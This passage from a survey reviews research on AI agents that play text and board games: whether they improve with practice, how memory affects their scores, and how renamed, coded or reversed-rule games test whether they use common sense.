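| It improved over playthroughs | It outscores the same agent starting afresh each time, on average over several sessions |
| Training improved it | It scores higher than before on games left out of the training |

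The best score in a series is poor evidence of improvement, because an agent that learns nothing can still get lucky once in 50 playthroughs. Even an agent that really improves may only have memorised a route through the game. To find out whether it has learned anything more general, researchers have to test it on a changed version of the game or on a different one.

### Fifty attempts at the same game

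*EvoTest* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of whether agents improve over repeated playthroughs. An agent plays a Jericho game for 50 episodes of at most 110 commands, starting from the same state each time. The six games are Detective, Library, Zork I, Zork III, Balances and Temple. The agent is graded on its total score over all 50 episodes as a share of the maximum possible, so improving early leads to a higher result than improving late.

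Their own agent, also called EvoTest, leaves the model's weights alone and changes its *configuration*. This consists of written instructions, a memory of commands that worked or failed, settings such as how random the model's choices are, and routines for consulting the memory and summarising progress. The agent repeats four steps:

1. A language model plays one episode with a fixed configuration.
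2. The agent adds to its memory the commands that came just before a gain in score, along with sequences that led nowhere.
3. A second model, the editor, reads the whole transcript and writes new configurations. Its orders are to turn useful commands into a walkthrough, list actions to avoid and, if the game is not yet won, plan what to explore next.
4. The agent chooses between the configuration it has just used and the new ones, taking the one with the highest value of this formula:

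```
average score so far  +  β × √( log N / (1 + n) )
```

N is the number of episodes played, n is how often the agent has used that configuration, and β sets how much it favours untried ones. He and colleagues say that the rule lets the agent return to a reliable older configuration when a new one performs poorly. But under the rule as written, the agent can't choose an older configuration once it has moved on from it. The rule still seems to help, since replacing it with a greedy choice cut the Detective result from 94% to 68%.

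These are some of the results with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the player, except that the GRPO row uses Qwen3-32B:

| Method | Detective | Library | Zork I | Zork III | Balances | Temple | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No learning | 21% | 15% | 3% | 5% | 11% | 8% | 11% |
| Earlier transcripts kept in context | 25% | 18% | 4% | 6% | 13% | 10% | 13% |
| Reflexion (adds a written critique after each episode) | 58% | 41% | 9% | 25% | 30% | 29% | 32% |
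| EvoPrompt (evolves the instructions only) | 65% | 48% | 10% | 30% | 24% | 27% | 34% |
| GRPO (RL on the weights after each episode) | 55% | 38% | 7% | 22% | 30% | 26% | 30% |
| EvoTest | 94% | 77% | 14% | 35% | 32% | 31% | 47% |

EvoTest was the only method to win any game, and most of its advantage comes from the two it won, Detective and Library. On the other four games it averaged 28%, against 23% for both Reflexion and EvoPrompt. In Zork I it scored 14%, or about 49 points. That is roughly half of XTX's average, but XTX had played 800,000 commands and EvoTest at most 5,500.

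In Library, the player has to get a biography out of the building. The agent began with a one-line instruction to explore and examine objects. It found the book, got stuck at the security alarm and kept re-locking the rare books room, as if leaving it unlocked had been the mistake. By episode 11, its instructions included asking a technician about the security gates. Asking earns no points but matters for a later puzzle, so an agent that learns only from reward would have trouble discovering that it is useful. The editor could guess this by reading the story. By the last episode, the instructions also warned against interacting with the gates directly, because this started an endless series of clarifying questions from the parser.

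EvoTest compares less favourably with GRPO when the models match. With Qwen3-32B as both player and editor, EvoTest averaged 35% on three games, compared with 31% for GRPO. In the main test, the editor was OpenAI's o3, which may have known some of these old games, so some of the apparent learning may be recall.

He and colleagues acknowledge that what the agent learns is brittle and might fail if a key were in a different room. This is unsurprising, because the editor is instructed to write a walkthrough.

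### A mistaken idea about a pair of scales

EvoTest's editor follows instructions that people wrote. *Meta-TTL* (Lou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes software that searches for better ones. The software runs several episodes of a training game, and a model then criticises how the editor handled them and proposes a revision to the editor's instructions. The software keeps the revision only if it leads to more improvement on a set of validation tasks. One of the resulting instructions is to check whether the player followed the editor's advice before deciding that the advice was wrong.

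The sessions have only six episodes of up to 50 commands. Lou and colleagues developed the instructions on Detective, Zork I and Temple, then tested them on Balances, Library and Zork III. They again measured the share of the maximum score, but gave later episodes more weight. On the three new games, Meta-TTL averaged 41%, compared with 33% for EvoTest and 23% for no learning. The same editor averaged 29% with unimproved instructions, which is the most useful comparison because only the instructions differ. Meta-TTL beat EvoTest in Balances and Library and was level with it in Zork III.

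In Balances, the player collects spells and has to work out where to use them. In one session, for example, Gemini 3 Flash played the game and GPT-5, as the editor, wrote a new list of commands for it after every episode. Gemini carried only this list into the next episode.

| Episode | New idea | What happened | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | None yet | Points for examining some furniture and some oats | 10 |
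| 2 | Cast *bozbar*, which gives an animal wings, on a horse | The horse flies the player over a chasm to a cave | 15 |
| 3 | Add a silver coin to the left side of the scales in the cave | The scales do not balance | 15 |
| 4 | Cast *urbzig*, which makes a dangerous object harmless, on the scales | The game rejects it | 15 |
| 5 | Replace the bronze coin with the silver one, and cast *urbzig* on a snake | The scales balance, and the snake turns into daffodils | 20 |
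| 6 | Cast *bozbar* on a tortoise | It flies away and leaves a scroll behind | 25 |

After episode 4, the editor checked the transcript and saw that the player had followed the advice exactly, so it dropped the idea of rewording the spell. It then reviewed what had been on the scales. The left side had become too light when the player copied the scroll lying there, and too heavy with the extra silver coin. The silver coin therefore had to replace the bronze one.

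The two wrong guesses didn't lower the score because every list began with the commands that had already earned 15 points. They also suggest that GPT-5 was not just recalling a walkthrough. The transcript shows which observation changed the plan, which a score alone can't show. However, the session was better than most, averaging 16.7 points per episode, compared with Meta-TTL's average of 13.7 for Balances over five runs.

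### Changing the odds of each command

Written advice works only if the player follows it, but just-in-time reinforcement learning (JitRL) acts directly on the player's choices. In *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a language model reads each finished playthrough and gives every command a reward for its contribution. The agent then stores each situation and command with the *return*, the discounted sum of the rewards from that point on.

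When the agent meets a similar situation, it looks up what happened before. The *advantage* of a command is its average return minus the average for everything tried in such situations. JitRL adds a multiple of the advantage, β, to the score that the model gives the command before turning scores into probabilities:

```
new probability  ∝  old probability × exp( β × advantage )
```

Suppose a player is standing at a trap door. In equal numbers of past trials, *take lantern* had an average return of 4 and *down* had an average return of 2. The overall average is 3, so their advantages are +1 and −1. If the model gave *take lantern* a probability of 0.2 and *down* 0.8, then with β at 1 the new probabilities are 0.65 and 0.35. *Take lantern* is now the more likely action, although the model's weights haven't changed. Li, Lin and colleagues prove that this formula gives the best trade-off between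 raising the estimated return and staying close to the model's original choices.

They tested it over 50 episodes with Gemini 2.5 Flash. These are average scores in points:

| Method | Library | Zork I | Zork III |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No learning | 10.0 | 8.5 | 0.2 |
| Earlier transcripts kept in context | 13.2 | 22.9 | 1.0 |
| EvoTest | 21.5 | 46.8 | 2.6 |
| JitRL | 25.9 | 53.0 | 3.1 |

JitRL scored 69 in its last episode of Zork I, close to the roughly 75 that Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, scored without practice in Gerrits's test. But JitRL can only choose among commands that its language model proposes, so it can't find a solution that needs any other command.

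Past success can also hold an agent back. If opening the first door earns points every time, JitRL keeps favouring it, even when the agent never gets any further. *Actions Should Earn Their Credit* (Sun, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents EARN, a method that gives less credit for progress the agent has made repeatedly. EARN tracks a score that the agent has reached more than once. Commands that lead beyond that score get high credit, rising to 1 for the command that earns the new points, while commands that only reach it again get less.

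EARN also stores a good route and replays it in the last four episodes, as long as each situation matches the recording. Sun and colleagues judge every method by its average score over those four episodes, which favours methods that stop exploring by then. With 50 episodes of 50 steps, EARN averaged 340 points in Detective, against 310 for both EvoTest and JitRL. EARN matched its own best score in every final episode, whereas JitRL did so only 5% of the time.

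Replay explains part of the gain. In shorter sessions of Zork: The Undiscovered Underground, EARN averaged 20.8 points with replay and 12.0 without it. JitRL averaged 6.3, so the revised credits seem to help as well. Replaying recorded actions is a sensible way to secure points, but points earned this way are weak evidence that the agent understands the game.

Sun and colleagues therefore also used ScienceWorld, where the objects, materials or layout can change between episodes. EARN clearly beat the other methods on two of the five tasks, testing whether things conduct electricity and doing the same with unknown substances. On the other three, it mostly tied with the best other method. More practice didn't raise its scores. Between the end of 10 episodes and the end of 30, its average fell from 87 to 75 on the first conductivity task and from 82 to 61 on the one with unknown substances.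 The comparison didn't include an agent without any learning, so it is unclear how much of EARN's score came from experience.

### Training the weights

Agents learn little through RL from a few episodes of a text game because rewards are so sparse. When Lou and colleagues gave every method the same small model, Qwen3-8B, GRPO averaged 11% on the three new games, compared with 9% for the untrained model and 20% for Meta-TTL. They also trained the weights of a small editor with GRPO, which took 1,920 practice runs and raised the result on new games from 16.8% to 17.4%. Improving the editor's written instructions instead raised it to 23.2% with 350 runs.

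When Wang and Ammanabrolu trained a model on many TextWorld games, some of its gains carried over to kinds of games it had not practised. This is better evidence of a general skill than a rising score in one game.

Changing the weights could also, in principle, teach a model a skill it lacks. EvoTest can only draw out abilities the model already has, as He and colleagues acknowledge. Better instructions won't supply spatial reasoning that is beyond the model, for example. But training is slow and needs powerful hardware. Each GRPO update in their test took 5 to 10 minutes on four high-end graphics processors, compared with 20 to 30 seconds for EvoTest's editor.

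### Practice at a board game

All these agents depend on software that decides what to keep from each attempt. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) describes a test in which models keep their own notes while playing Earthborne Rangers, a fairly obscure card-based game about exploring a wilderness. They have a rulebook and a card database. Epoch AI, a research organisation, chose the game because models are unlikely to have memorised it and it needs little spatial reasoning.

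In July 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no improvement over 30 playthroughs and stayed far below an expert's 20 out of 21 objectives. They explored too little, often repeating the same type of deck even though the early playthroughs didn't count. Fatigue shortens the day, and GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 accumulated 2.1 points of it per round, compared with about 0.6 for an expert and 3.5 for random play.

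The result is already out of date. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* tracks later models and measures learning better. To separate the effect of practice from initial ability, Epoch gives a model eight practice playthroughs and then two that count, and compares the better of those two with the model's result when it gets only two playthroughs in total. In July, the difference was zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from practice in one setting, and other leading models gained two or three.

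High scores need to be interpreted as carefully here as in text games. Epoch AI reported in October that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in over half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which the best human player had also used. Epoch has since banned the card, because a model that finds one trick can skip most of the strategy the benchmark is supposed to measure. Even with the ban, models now score above the median of the 13 people who completed the human test.

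### Memory and learning

If a model forgets what it has worked out, it can look as if it never worked it out. The clearest evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of abstract turn-based games in which the player must discover both the rules and the goal. When it launched, every leading model scored below 1%, according to R&D World. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the model in two harnesses. The standard one carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. The other also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

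| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Reasoning preserved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings, but the gap is large at every setting. Both columns use the same weights and games, so the difference comes from what the model can keep between moves. More effort generally helps in the standard harness but makes almost no difference when the model's reasoning is preserved, possibly because without its earlier reasoning the model has to work out the same rules repeatedly. With its reasoning preserved and effort at maximum, the model also needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels.

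Astra adapted to these games while playing them, so its low score in the standard harness would have been a misleading measure of its ability to learn. Some text-game results may also be misleading. Cui and colleagues discarded each model's reasoning after every command, so their scores may understate what the models could have worked out.

However, a model also has to make good use of what it keeps. Earlier transcripts in context raised the average in He and colleagues' test by only two points, though they helped more with Zork I in the JitRL test. The models in Epoch's July test could keep notes but didn't improve. An outside audit found that they left contradictions uncorrected and filled the notes with irrelevant anecdotes. Even with an expert's strategy guide, the models gained only 2 to 3.5 objectives, although a more detailed guide later helped more.

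Keeping more text can help one model and hurt another. Epoch varied how much text a model could accumulate before the software condensed it. With the lower limit, Claude Fable 5 did 11.9 percentage points worse, but GPT-5.5 did 13.3 points better.

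## What common sense do text games reward, and do agents use it?

Everyday knowledge lets a newcomer to a text game make good guesses before trying anything. Five kinds of it are useful:

| Kind of knowledge | Commands it suggests | What the player has to know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Affordances | *climb tree*, *take egg* | People can climb trees and pick up eggs |
| Usual locations | *take dirty underpants from work table*, *put dirty underpants in washing machine* | Dirty clothes belong in the wash |
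| Preconditions | *take lantern*, *turn on lantern*, *down* | Nobody can see underground without a light |
| Physical and chemical change | *put ice in pot*, *put pot on stove*, *turn on stove*, *wait* | Heat melts ice |
| Social expectation | *take biography*, *ask technician about security gates* | Staff can help with the equipment they look after |

Most tests of common sense in text games are about objects rather than people. One exception is MACHIAVELLI, which *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) describes as a choice-based game for evaluating social decisions.

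An agent that picks up the lantern before going underground may be using *learned* or *imported* common sense. Learned common sense comes from acting. For example, an RL agent may have met the grue hundreds of times and found that it scores higher when it has the lantern. Imported common sense comes from outside the game, either from a language model's pretraining on text or from a database the agent can consult. *Authored* common sense is what the designer wrote into the rules, such as that a lantern lights up a cellar. These rules determine which guesses earn points, and they can be arbitrary, like the rule in the cooking games that a barbecue always grills.

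A score alone doesn't show whether an agent learned or imported its common sense, because both lead to the same commands. Researchers can tell the two apart by changing the game. If the objects are new, memorising where the old ones go no longer helps. Nonsense names make most imported knowledge useless but still let an agent learn. Reversed rules make imported knowledge a handicap. To check authored common sense, researchers can ask people whether they agree with the game.

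### Tidying a house

Knowing where people keep apples helps a player find one faster only if the game puts apples there, and TextWorld's basic generator doesn't. Murugesan, Atzeni and colleagues therefore used TextWorld's engine to build TextWorld Commonsense, or TWC (*Text-based RL Agents with Commonsense Knowledge*, 2020). The player has to tidy a house by putting each object where people usually keep it. In one game, dirty grey underpants are on a work table in a laundry room, which also has a washing machine, a clothes dryer, a shelf and a bench. The player earns the point only by putting them in the washing machine. If the underpants were clean but wet, the dryer would be a better choice, so the agent has to pay attention to the adjective as well as the noun.

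Murugesan and colleagues took their objects from picture dictionaries and vocabulary pages for English learners. They collected 190 objects, 56 places to put them and 8 types of room, and listed the sensible places for each object. They avoided existing databases of common sense because some agents would be allowed to consult one.

Ten people then checked the authored knowledge. They accepted placements that the game counts as right in 669 of 700 judgements, but they also accepted placements that it counts as wrong in 47 of 300 (16%). Murugesan and colleagues had deliberately picked wrong places that resembled the right ones, so such disagreements are probably rarer in an ordinary game. Still, an agent can lose points in TWC for a choice that many people would make.

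The agents chose from a list of admissible commands and could issue up to 50 per game. Some could also consult ConceptNet, a large graph of everyday facts such as "apple, at location, refrigerator". Only 12.2% of the right placements are covered by a single link in ConceptNet, so an agent often has to combine several. To work out that a cap belongs on a hat rack, for example, it can follow links from cap to head, head to hat, and hat to hat rack.

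Murugesan and colleagues trained the agents on two-thirds of the objects and tested them on new games with either the same objects or the remaining third. These are average scores for the medium games, which have two or three objects in one room:

| What the agent had | Familiar objects | Unseen objects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text only | 74% | 52% |
| Text and ConceptNet links | 78% | 56% |
| Text and links chosen by people | 88% | 71% |
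| Text with Numberbatch | 85% | 80% |
| Text with Numberbatch and ConceptNet links | 87% | 71% |

Numberbatch represents each word as a list of numbers, as the text-only agent does, but its training data includes ConceptNet as well as text.

The ConceptNet links raised the score on unseen objects by only four points, much less than the variation between runs. Murugesan and colleagues say that the agent with common-sense knowledge beat the text-only agent in all cases, but in the hard games with familiar objects it scored 51% and the text-only agent scored 54%. Numberbatch raised the score on unseen objects by 28 points, and adding the ConceptNet links to Numberbatch made the result worse. An earlier paper, *Enhancing Text-based Reinforcement Learning Agents with Commonsense Knowledge* (2020), had also found that too much common-sense knowledge could overwhelm an agent. In the hard games,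 which have six or seven objects in one or two rooms, no agent scored above 29% on unseen objects.

Sixteen people played the same games, choosing commands from a menu. They played until everything was in its place, so they always got full marks, and they used close to the minimum number of commands. An easy game takes two commands, but the text-only agent averaged about 18 with familiar objects and 20 with unseen ones.

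Results on familiar objects can't show where an agent's knowledge came from, since it could have learned from reward that caps go on the hat rack. Unseen objects are a better test of knowledge from outside the game. Results on these objects suggest that such knowledge helps, but that the form in which an agent receives it matters a lot.

These results describe agents from 2020. TextWorldExpress includes a version of TWC, and the best language model on Cui and colleagues' leaderboard scores close to the maximum across that simulator's games. Language models also seem to have useful knowledge about where things are in a home, based on results from Huang and colleagues' household worlds.

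### Knowing science and doing it

Wang, Jansen and colleagues (2022), in *ScienceWorld*, built a text game for testing physical, chemical and biological knowledge. It has ten locations, up to 200 types of object and 30 tasks from the elementary school science curriculum. Unlike in TextWorld, many processes continue by themselves:

- **Heat.** Objects in the same container exchange heat at a rate that depends on their materials. Substances melt, boil and catch fire at roughly realistic temperatures. A hot object in a wooden cupboard can set the cupboard alight and warm the rest of the kitchen.
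- **Electricity.** The player builds simple circuits by connecting one terminal to another. Every object has terminals, so the player can use a metal fork in place of a wire.
- **Biology.** A plant grows from a seed in stages if it has water and soil, and dies if it doesn't. Bees carry pollen between flowers, and the new plants inherit traits such as flower colour.

The game also has some chemical reactions, such as rusting and mixing paint, and blocks that slide down slopes.

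In one task, the player has to find out whether a metal fork conducts electricity. To test it, the player carries the fork from the kitchen to a workshop, wires it into a circuit with a battery and a light bulb, and sees whether the bulb lights up. If the fork conducts, it goes in a blue box, and otherwise in a green one. A player who already knows that metal conducts can skip the experiment, so a second version of the task uses a material the player can't already know about, such as "unknown substance B".

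Wang and colleagues tested whether models that could answer science questions could also carry out the experiments in a text game. At the time, the best question-answering models got more than 90% of multiple-choice science questions right. They further trained an 11-billion-parameter model designed for such questions on transcripts of correct play, and it averaged 8% of the points. DRRN, which had 1.5 million parameters and started with no knowledge of science, averaged 17% after learning by playing.

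This is weaker evidence of a gap between knowing and doing than it seems. The large model received only the task, the two latest observations and its previous command, so it could easily lose track of a long experiment that it understood. Wang and colleagues also found that the agents had trouble with basics such as finding their way around and putting liquids in containers. The agents rarely got far enough for scientific knowledge to matter.

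The scores have since risen a great deal. Some of the newer figures come from Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, who trained small language models with RL:

| Agent | Measure | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11-billion-parameter model, 2022 | Average points | 8% |
| DRRN, 2022 | Average points | 17% |
| Best model on Cui and colleagues' leaderboard | Average points | 93.1% |
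| Qwen3-4B, untrained, 2026 | Tasks completed | 5.2% |
| Qwen3-4B after RL, 2026 | Tasks completed | 54.9% |

The leaderboard models played without practice on the game, so language models can now perform elementary science experiments, not only explain them, although small models still need practice. Some tasks remain much harder than others. When Sun and colleagues gave Gemma-4-31B ten attempts at each of five tasks, several methods got full marks for melting a substance, but none averaged more than 35 out of 100 on the task with plants.

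A high average score doesn't show whether a model did the experiment or remembered the answer. Comparing the paired tasks, one with named materials and one with unknown ones, can help. With EARN, Gemma scored higher on the named materials after 10 and 30 episodes but lower after 20, so recalling which materials conduct seems to have given little advantage. But an agent that guesses between the two boxes will be right about half the time, so researchers have to look at its commands to be sure it tested the substance.

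*Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) judges that ScienceWorld requires more common-sense reasoning than ALFWorld, but reports that important objects turn up in fewer different places there. An agent that trains on the game can memorise those places without knowing anything about houses.

### Replacing the words with codes

If agents use common sense to play text games, they should do worse when the words have no meaning. Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht (2021) tested this in *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded*, using DRRN on 12 Jericho games. They replaced each observation and command with an arbitrary code, so the living room in Zork I became 0x6fc and *move rug* became 0x3a04.

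The lists of numbers that DRRN learns for similar texts are usually similar. In the coded version, each text had a fixed random list, so changing a single word produced a completely unrelated one. Yao and colleagues also tried a milder change, in which the commands stayed in English but the agent saw only the name of its location. These are the average shares of the maximum score:

| What the agent received | Score at the end of training | Best score during training |
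| --- | --- | --- |
| Full text | 21% | 38% |
| Codes | 25% | 39% |
| Location name, with commands in English | 12% | 35% |

The agent that saw only codes did slightly better on average than the one that could read. It scored lower in only one game, Zork I, where it averaged 35.5 points and the reading agent averaged 39.4. In Pentari, it scored almost twice as high as the reading agent.

A person could barely play the coded games, but DRRN was trained and tested on the same game. Over many playthroughs, it could learn that 0x3a04 is a good choice at 0x6fc without learning that either code has anything to do with a rug. The list of admissible commands also kept the number of choices small enough to memorise.

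The results with location names support this explanation. The name "Living Room" is the same before and after the player moves the rug, so the agent can't tell the two situations apart. The codes preserved that difference, which helped the agent more than the meaning of the words did. Yao and colleagues suggest that random codes may even make learning easier, because one extra word in a long description can change which command is best.

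When each game's random events could vary, the agents given text and those given codes both averaged about 17% in a single run of each game.

The meaning of the text did help in other ways. Yao and colleagues trained another agent to work out which command had come between two observations, an idea that XTX later used for its exploration bonus. In three runs of Zork I, this agent's best scores were 54, 94 and 113, an average of 87, while no other agent got past 55 in any run. They then trained each agent briefly on Zork III, starting with whatever it had learned about language in Zork I. The agent trained to work out commands scored about 1 point out of 7, compared with about 0.3 for the coded agent, which had learned nothing reusable about language.

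The coded games show that what an RL agent learns by practising a game can fully account for its score in that game. We can't tell from them whether an agent would use knowledge from outside the game when playing a new one, where such knowledge would be most useful.

### Do language models depend on the words?

Yao and colleagues' result doesn't extend to language models that play a game for the first time. Such a model hasn't had thousands of playthroughs to learn what an arbitrary code like 0x3a04 does, and its pretraining can't help. It would have to explore blindly, as a person would.

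Language models trained on a game are closer to DRRN. *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) tested several on ALFWorld, including a 7-billion-parameter model trained with GiGPO, an RL method. At each step, these models receive a description of what is in front of them and a list of admissible commands. The list reveals the main fact in the description, because it includes *take bowl 1 from cabinet 4* only if that bowl is in the cabinet.

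Chen and Chen removed the descriptions, or added false *take* commands to the list so that it no longer showed where the target was. The GiGPO model's success in 134 unseen games changed as follows:

| What the model received | Success |
| --- | --- |
| Normal descriptions and list | 91.8% |
| No descriptions | 74.6% |
| List with false commands | 83.6% |
| No descriptions, and list with false commands | 23.9% |

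The model could therefore finish most games without reading any descriptions if it had an accurate list. The commands were still in English, so the model could use their meaning, unlike when playing with codes.

Chen and Chen also wrote a short script, Patrol, that plays without understanding language. It counts how often each type of object appeared in each type of furniture in the training games, then searches the likeliest places first, checking only whether the target is there. Once it has the target, it follows a fixed routine for the type of task, such as cleaning the object and putting it away. Patrol won all 134 unseen games in an average of 9.7 steps, while the expert program that comes with ALFWorld won 90.3%.

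Patrol's frequency table is a simple form of learned knowledge about where objects usually are. It would work just as well if every bowl had a nonsense name, as long as the name was the same in training and testing. Chen and Chen acknowledge that the table works because ALFWorld arranges its homes in similar ways. A high score on ALFWorld, at least after training, is therefore not evidence that a model brought common sense to the game, or even that it reads the game's text.

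When Chen and Chen told the GiGPO model a false location for the target, it went there first in every game, and its success rate fell to 64.9%. They also made some actions have no effect, with the game replying "Nothing happens." The model retried the failed action in only 13 of 403 cases. It usually reacted later, when the next step turned out to be impossible. A person who failed to pick up a bowl would normally notice straight away.

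### Renaming the objects

Several experiments from 2026 rename things in games that language models play without training. The results depend a lot on the type of new name.

*Lomekwi* (2026), a test of whether models can discover how to use tools, first replaced object names with pronounceable nonsense such as "mifkand", but the model made up a fantasy game around the words. Random strings such as "5GOSZE6r" prevented this, but the model failed to keep track of what it was holding, tried to use objects that didn't exist and solved none of 40 games. The developers settled on single letters as object names.

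A fall in the score after renaming doesn't prove that a model had been relying on common sense, since the new names may just be hard to keep track of. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026), however, found that renaming made models only slightly worse overall at 35 games defined by formal rules. Random strings did the least harm, so the models could evidently reason with unfamiliar names. Ordinary words whose meanings conflicted with the rules did the most harm.

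*HERO'S JOURNEY* (Zheng, Misra and colleagues, 2026) uses a text game to compare meaningful and nonsense names directly. The player reads accounts of earlier warriors and has to work out which weapon defeats which guardian. For example, a guardian's class might determine the weapon's size, and the guardian's role might determine its colour. The player then has to travel to the armoury, buy the right weapon and take it to the guardian. In other versions, the hidden rule adds a step, such as drinking a potion before or after buying the weapon.

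The score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher for players who need fewer attempts. For GPT-5.4-mini, nonsense names such as "krev_A" changed the score by only 0.001. Qwen3.5-27B did slightly better with nonsense names when it had to choose a weapon. Seven people played one version of each task and averaged 0.64, compared with 0.51 for the best of the six models. People were also much better at explaining the rule.

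Zheng and colleagues deliberately made their game's rules arbitrary, so knowing about real rangers and swords couldn't help. The game tests whether a model can learn a rule written for the game from examples, so its results don't show that models lack common sense or fail to use it. To detect knowledge brought from outside the game, researchers would need to rename things in a game whose rules match everyday life, where meaningful names should give an advantage.

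Aiken's zork-bench, which can change the facts of Zork I, tests the narrower question of whether a model remembers that particular game. *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026) instead rewords ALFWorld instructions so that agents need outside knowledge. For example, "apple" becomes "gala". Nothing in the game connects the two words, so the agent must already know that a gala is a kind of apple.

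### Reversing the rules

Games that reverse common-sense rules are a stricter test because an agent has to give up an assumption that is normally right. *WALL-E 2.0* (2025) uses Mars, a survival game in which building a table may require diamonds instead of wood. An agent that relies on prior knowledge will collect the wrong materials until it notices that they don't work.

The clearest recent figures come from *SciGame* (2026), a set of scientific discovery games rather than a text game with a parser. Models have to work out a real or altered law from observations. Given four observations of real laws, nine models averaged 58.6% on the tasks *SciGame* calls historical and 21.3% on those it calls temporal. With altered laws, they did better on the temporal tasks. Even GPT-6 Astra, choosing its own observations, solved only 1.7% of the historical tasks and 16.7% of the temporal ones.

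*SciGame* suggests that familiar knowledge kept models from accepting the altered laws. The altered laws may also have been harder to work out, since four observations were often enough for a real law but not for an altered one. That could explain a general fall in scores, but not by itself why the easiest tasks became the hardest. The result suggests that common sense brought into a game can hurt as well as help. People also have strong expectations about how the world works, so a comparison with human players would help show whether the models have unusual difficulty setting theirs aside.

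Reinforcement learning (RL) may not correct an agent's wrong assumption. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studies this with short text puzzles in which every obstacle has a usual tool, such as a key for a chest or a torch for a wall of ice. The agent gets a reward only for clearing all the obstacles and leaving in time. If the usual tool fails, the agent has to decide how long to keep trying it before switching to another. An agent that never switches never gets a reward for using the other tool, so RL can't reinforce that choice.

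Exploring before acting on an assumption can help. Ye and colleagues changed ALFWorld by moving objects, altering the conditions for certain actions and adding distracting objects. A model trained only to complete tasks did much worse in the changed games. A model also rewarded for exploring declined less, and it declined least when it could look around before it was given its task.

The quality of the exploration matters too. In ScienceWorld, Ye and colleagues had various models explore for up to 100 steps without a task, then gave their findings to an untrained Qwen3-4B. Claude Opus 4.5 found 89.3% of the important places, objects and possible actions on a checklist, and its findings raised Qwen's success rate by 11.7 percentage points. Qwen's own exploration covered 29.3% of the checklist and lowered its success rate by 0.9 points.

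## What can a text game not show about human common sense?

In a text game, a player who types *open jar* may get the reply "You open the jar." A person in a kitchen who wants to open a jar with a stiff lid has much more to do:

| Part of the task | What the game supplies | What a person does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dividing the scene into objects | A list: a jar, a spoon and a plate | Sees where the jar ends and the shelf begins, even if a box hides half of it |
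| Identifying the object | The word "jar" | Recognises a jar of an unfamiliar shape, and sees that its lid screws on |
| Choosing the relevant facts | "The jar is closed." | Looks at the lid, ignores the label and notices that their own hands are wet |
| Moving | *open jar* | Grips the jar and the lid, twists, and squeezes harder if the lid slips |
| Checking the result | "You open the jar." | Feels the lid give, and can tell a turning lid from a slipping hand |

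The easiest omission to overlook is the choice of relevant facts. A shelf has countless properties, and if the description mentions only the closed jar, the player doesn't have to work out which of them matter.

If a jar lid is stuck, a person might run it under hot water, grip it with a towel or ask someone stronger. In a text game, these solutions work only if a designer has written them. TextWorld's basic rules include open and closed containers but no stiff lids. A designer could add a stiff lid that hot water loosens, and a player who thought of using the hot tap would show real knowledge about the world, though the player still wouldn't have to grip anything.

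### Three arguments about perception and action

Three papers from 2020 argue that contact with the world matters for common sense or language, but they make different claims. The first is mainly about what researchers should test.

Shanahan, Crosby and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Common Sense of Animals* (2020), argue that human common sense rests on an understanding of objects, space and causality that many animals share. One part of this understanding is the *obstruction principle*, that the surface of one solid object is a barrier to another. This explains why a jar holds its contents when carried and why nobody can reach them with the lid on. In TextWorld, a player can't take food from a closed container because the rule for *take* requires an open one. That rule doesn't imply that an open jar will spill if it tips over, so a designer would have to write another rule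 for spilling.

Shanahan and colleagues want tests in which superficial learning fails. Seed and colleagues gave rooks a transparent tube containing food and a trap. Pulling a stick one way brought the food out, and pulling it the other way dropped the food into the trap. The experimenters then rearranged the parts. A bird that had learned only an association should have failed, but some birds succeeded within a few trials. Shanahan and colleagues propose similar tests for RL agents in simulated 3D worlds, and would count a success only if it needed no further training.

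They also consider it unconvincing to train an agent on one style of container and test it on another. By that standard, a TextWorld agent that trains on fridges and then opens a jar has shown very little, since the same rule covers both. A text game can partly reproduce some of their other tests. For example, it could describe someone hiding food under one of three cups and then swapping two of the cups. The player would have to infer where the food is, but because the cups have names, the player wouldn't have to follow them by eye.

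Bisk and colleagues divide the experience a system can learn from into five *world scopes*: a small collection of texts, the internet, perception, embodiment and social life. Each adds something that a learner can't get from the one before. For instance, an agent that has watched a great deal of video but never thrown a plate may not know whether a paper or a ceramic one makes the better frisbee.

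Under Bisk and colleagues' definition, a learner is not embodied if someone could list all its possible actions and their consequences. TextWorld's engine can produce such a list for a small game. The definition is very strict, though, and they acknowledge that even the actions in complex simulators can be enumerated. Text games also don't fit neatly into the five scopes. The player can act and find out what happens, which reading the internet doesn't allow, but it perceives only text.

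*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) defines meaning as a relation between language and something outside it, mainly what a speaker intends to communicate. In the paper's thought experiment, two people on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable and learns to predict the replies, then cuts it and impersonates one of them. It gets through small talk. But when the other person describes a new coconut catapult, the octopus can't build one, because it doesn't know what "coconut" and "rope" refer to. When a bear attacks and the person asks how to make a weapon from sticks, the octopus has no useful advice.

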